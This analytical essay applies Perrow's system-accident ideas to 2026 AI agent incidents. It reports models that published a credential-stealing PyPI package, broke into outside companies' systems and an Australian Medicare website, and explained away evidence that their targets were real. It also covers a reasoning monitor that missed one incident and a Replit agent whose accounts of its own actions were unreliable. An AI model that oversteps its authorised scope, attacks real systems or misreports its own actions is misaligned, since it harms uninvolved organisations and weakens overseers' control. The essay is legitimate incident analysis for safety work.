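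The model needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it needed a phone number to get an email address. It tried and failed to find money for a phone number, but eventually found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. The package was public for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. One of the 15 systems that installed it belonged to a security company, whose scanner routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. Code hidden in the package sent the scanner's login details back to the model, which used them to get into the company's database.

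That company had no part in the exercise, and the model did not know it existed. Nobody designing the test would have thought a malware scanner was connected to it. The scanner was a safety device that became a way for the damage to spread, like the valve light at Three Mile Island. PyPI could remove the package, and the company could change its passwords, but neither could take back what the model had already copied.

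### Would knowing have been enough?

Anthropic's staff would almost certainly have prevented these incidents if they had known about the internet connection. Anthropic began its review on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, as soon as it found signs of internet access. The disclosure test is therefore positive, at least for the people running the cybersecurity tests.

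A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, makes the result look less general. AISI staff had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 still went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent), affecting real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent, but it is clearly not negligible.

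The British testers at AISI knew what the model could reach but evidently did not expect it to use the connection as it did. Anthropic's staff had never wanted a connection and would have closed it if they had known about it. AISI had left its connection open deliberately, so knowing about it gave the testers no reason to act. In this respect AISI was more like an airline after November 2018, which knew about MCAS but still had to fly with it. AISI no longer allows internet access by default.

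The models' prompts also stated, falsely, that there was no internet. In July, Anthropic considered this the main explanation and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It suggested that a prompt with clear limits on which systems Claude could attack would probably have kept it off the internet altogether.

By September, Anthropic had experimental evidence against much of this. Its researchers restarted the models from particular points in the recorded runs, changed the evidence in front of them and watched whether they acted differently. Anthropic found that the answer depended on the model:

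- Mythos 5 was more likely to mention possible real harm when the signs of reality became clearer, but it behaved much as before. Only unambiguous proof made it stop.
- Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real and assumed that attacking it was part of the task. Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made it go ahead much less often.
- The internal research model, which had stopped by itself in the original run, kept attacking in most of the repeats.

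In another experiment, the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the run, without the history. These copies were much more likely to see signs of a real system, so the evidence was good enough and the original model had discounted it while pursuing the task. Unlike MCAS, which read only one angle-of-attack vane, Mythos 5 had conflicting evidence and explained it away.

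There is some evidence that neither interactive complexity nor tight coupling was the main problem. A model that does harm even when it has good information might simply be called a faulty part. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The choice of model therefore made a large difference.

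But the faulty part could not have hurt anybody without the open connection. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened on a properly isolated network. Perrow also never required the parts in a system accident to be free of faults.

### Ten hours and nobody watching

The Lion Air 610 crew had about six minutes, while the shortest of Anthropic's seven runs lasted about ten hours. Someone following any of those runs could have stopped it, but the models worked without human turns and nobody was reading the record as it grew. Anthropic did not find the earliest incident, from January 2026, until August. When it contacted the affected organisations in July, the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

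More time would have made no difference, because it took weeks or months just to notice the problem. The MAX crews noticed theirs within seconds but had difficulty diagnosing it.

Whether this counts as interactive complexity depends on how one reads Perrow's phrase "not visible". The logs recorded all the models' actions, so anyone who looked could have seen them. Anthropic accepts that checking the connections beforehand, monitoring the logs in real time or reading the transcripts more thoroughly could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. An unread log seems more like poor supervision than complexity. But Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs, and that volume makes the distinction less sharp.

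The other form of slack, a way to stop the action, would have been much more useful. Anthropic ships its public models with classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests, but it had turned them off for the tests to measure what the models could do without them. That left a sealed network as the remaining protection. Boeing had bypassed the column cutout for a similar reason and relied on pilots instead.

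Anthropic later checked which of its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth.

| Safeguard | Result on the three incidents |
|---|---|
| Classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a public model | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers in the automatic mode of Claude Code | Would have blocked two |
| New monitors that block actions as they happen | Catch such behaviour reliably |
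| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident |

The last row is a good example of what Perrow calls indirect information. The monitor read the model's written reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as simulated, and concluded that no real harm was occurring.

The results are encouraging for the slack test but should be discounted somewhat. A company that builds a monitor after an incident will make sure it catches that incident. A classifier also works only if someone foresaw at least the type of dangerous action it has to recognise, whereas the column cutout worked regardless of what had moved the stabilizer. The public classifiers provide the fairest test because Anthropic's products already used them.

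The early Opus 4.6 run may have needed only a simpler remedy. According to Anthropic, the model broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task, so a working way to abort might have prevented the break-ins. This explanation is provisional because Anthropic had studied this run less closely than the others.

### The Medicare portal

An agent can also gain an ability that nobody gave it and that no manual could have listed in advance. For example, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data.

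A similar incident had happened in Australia a month earlier. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. An internal OpenAI agent was assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. Then, between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, it broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

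The agent had found a way to make the server run commands without a password. It read parts of the site's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records, personal information or login details, or that it had deleted anything. The damage was therefore slight, although the agent did read non-public data, which can't be undone.

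Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the breach happened while it was training an internal model that lacked the safeguards of its public products. OpenAI knew those safeguards were missing, but Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, had no way of knowing, so that part of the model's authority was undisclosed. Another part was unknown to both, because it came from a flaw in the server that neither knew about.

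What happened afterwards was more like concealment, or at least like slow disclosure.

| Period in 2026 | Days | Who knew about the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 | OpenAI, while the agency found its email and checked the claim |

The division between the first two periods is approximate. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of runs, and may have found it earlier. The team then emailed Services Australia's address for public tip-offs, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

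A warning that an AI agent without the usual safeguards was looking into medical spending would hardly have helped Services Australia prevent the breach, because the agency had not discovered the flaw it needed to repair. Faster disclosure after the breach would have helped, however. The agency confirmed on 15 September that the flaw existed, so other intruders could presumably have used it during the 29 days or more in which OpenAI knew and the agency did not.

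In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI concedes that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers soon afterwards, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) describes a similar admission. These apologies cover both the intrusion and the delay in notification, which are separate failures because prompt notice would not have prevented the intrusion.

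The slack test leads to much the same conclusion here as for Anthropic's runs. Extra time would not have helped, because OpenAI took weeks to notice. A rule that stopped the agent from sending instructions to outside servers without approval would probably have prevented the breach. If the agent had also been required to pause after its failed attempt on the health institute, a reviewer could have treated that attempt as a warning and acted on it.

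### The cases under the two tests

The readings in this table are this reference's own. Other people could reasonably fill in several of the cells differently.

| Case | Could people undo the harm? | Disclosure test | Slack test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT switching | Yes, each switch was temporary | Partly: it would have ended the secrecy but not the switching | Yes, with an off switch |
| Replit | Yes, by rollback | Doubtful | Yes, with enforced approval |
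| Anthropic's tests | Only in part | Yes for the staff, mixed for the models | Yes with an automatic block, no with more time |
| UK government tests | Unclear | No, the testers already knew of the access | Unclear |
| Medicare portal | Only in part | No for the breach, yes for the delay | Probably yes with a block, no with more time |

Slack helps more than disclosure here, but only if it provides a way to stop or undo the action. More time would not have helped in either of the cases where the table lists it separately. In the Replit case, the deletion apparently happened too quickly for anyone to intervene, although that claim comes from the agent, whose other statements were unreliable.

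The advantage of blocking over disclosure may also come partly from how the tests work. In hindsight, a well-chosen block would have prevented almost any accident, whereas with disclosure someone still has to understand the information and act on it. A fairer test would compare an ordinary warning with an ordinary safeguard, and the Anthropic runs come closest to allowing this. Classifiers already in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three incidents, and clearer evidence, even short of certainty, made a marked difference to one of the three models.

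### How the rival predictions fared

Anthropic's tests fit the prediction that interactive complexity causes surprising failures even when nobody is in a hurry. The tests ran for hours, and the worst depended on an imaginary instruction sheet, a public software library and a stranger's malware scanner. The Medicare breach fits less well, because it involved only one flaw in one server.

If tight coupling is the explanation, harm should cluster in fast, irreversible actions. The Medicare agent needed about an hour, and the malicious package was public for about as long. Once the data had left, nobody could retrieve it. Lemkin's database was also lost quickly, but a working rollback prevented a disaster and left Replit only embarrassed. The comparison favours coupling, but it is rough because the cases differ in many other ways.

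If both properties matter, the worst harm should come from actions that are hidden and hard to reverse. The intrusions into real companies fit that description if "hidden" includes capabilities that nobody knew about. If "hidden" covers only what a vendor has withheld, the one clear example is ChatGPT's switching, which was easy to reverse and did little damage. We therefore cannot use these cases to test the combination that mattered on the MAX.

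The remaining prediction is that failures come from defects a vendor already knew about and put off fixing. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same behaviour in documents that accompanied earlier models, including one model's search for users' login details. But the company's checks before release did not reveal anything this serious, and it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. The case is quite different from that of the Patriot battery, for which a fix already existed. Anthropic seems to have known about a general weakness but not worked out where it would do harm.

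### Which failures become known

Incident records can be wrong about whether a failure was reversible, which matters for judging how tightly coupled a system is. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) is an entry in a public database of AI incidents, with a description written by an AI system. It says that the deletion led to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin had reported recovering the data at least a day before the entry's date. Counting irreversible failures from such entries would overstate the importance of tight coupling.

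The cases are also a poor sample of how agents fail. Users seldom tell the press about mistakes they quickly undo, so lasting harm is likely to be over-represented. Anthropic and OpenAI found most of their incidents by searching old records, and other companies may not have searched. Even a serious search can miss incidents, as Anthropic's first did when it overlooked a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further case as serious.

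Those numbers are unusual in giving some idea of how many runs passed without trouble. The first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, which is one in

141,006 ÷ 6 = 23,501.

In the British tests, the rate was about one in five. The two figures are compatible because every British run had internet access by design, while Anthropic's total included all the runs in which Claude might have had it. Neither figure describes ordinary use, in which the safeguards are on and people aren't asking the model to break into computers. There is no comparable count of uneventful use for Replit's agent or ChatGPT's switching, so these reports don't show how often a freeze worked or a switch helped.

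Most information about the Claude incidents comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people see its models. Anthropic's account became harsher between July and September, when the company withdrew its confident statements about what Claude had believed. METR, an independent AI evaluator, has agreed to investigate all four incidents with access to the transcripts and Anthropic's staff. METR's findings could change the interpretations in the table, particularly on whether better information would have stopped the models.
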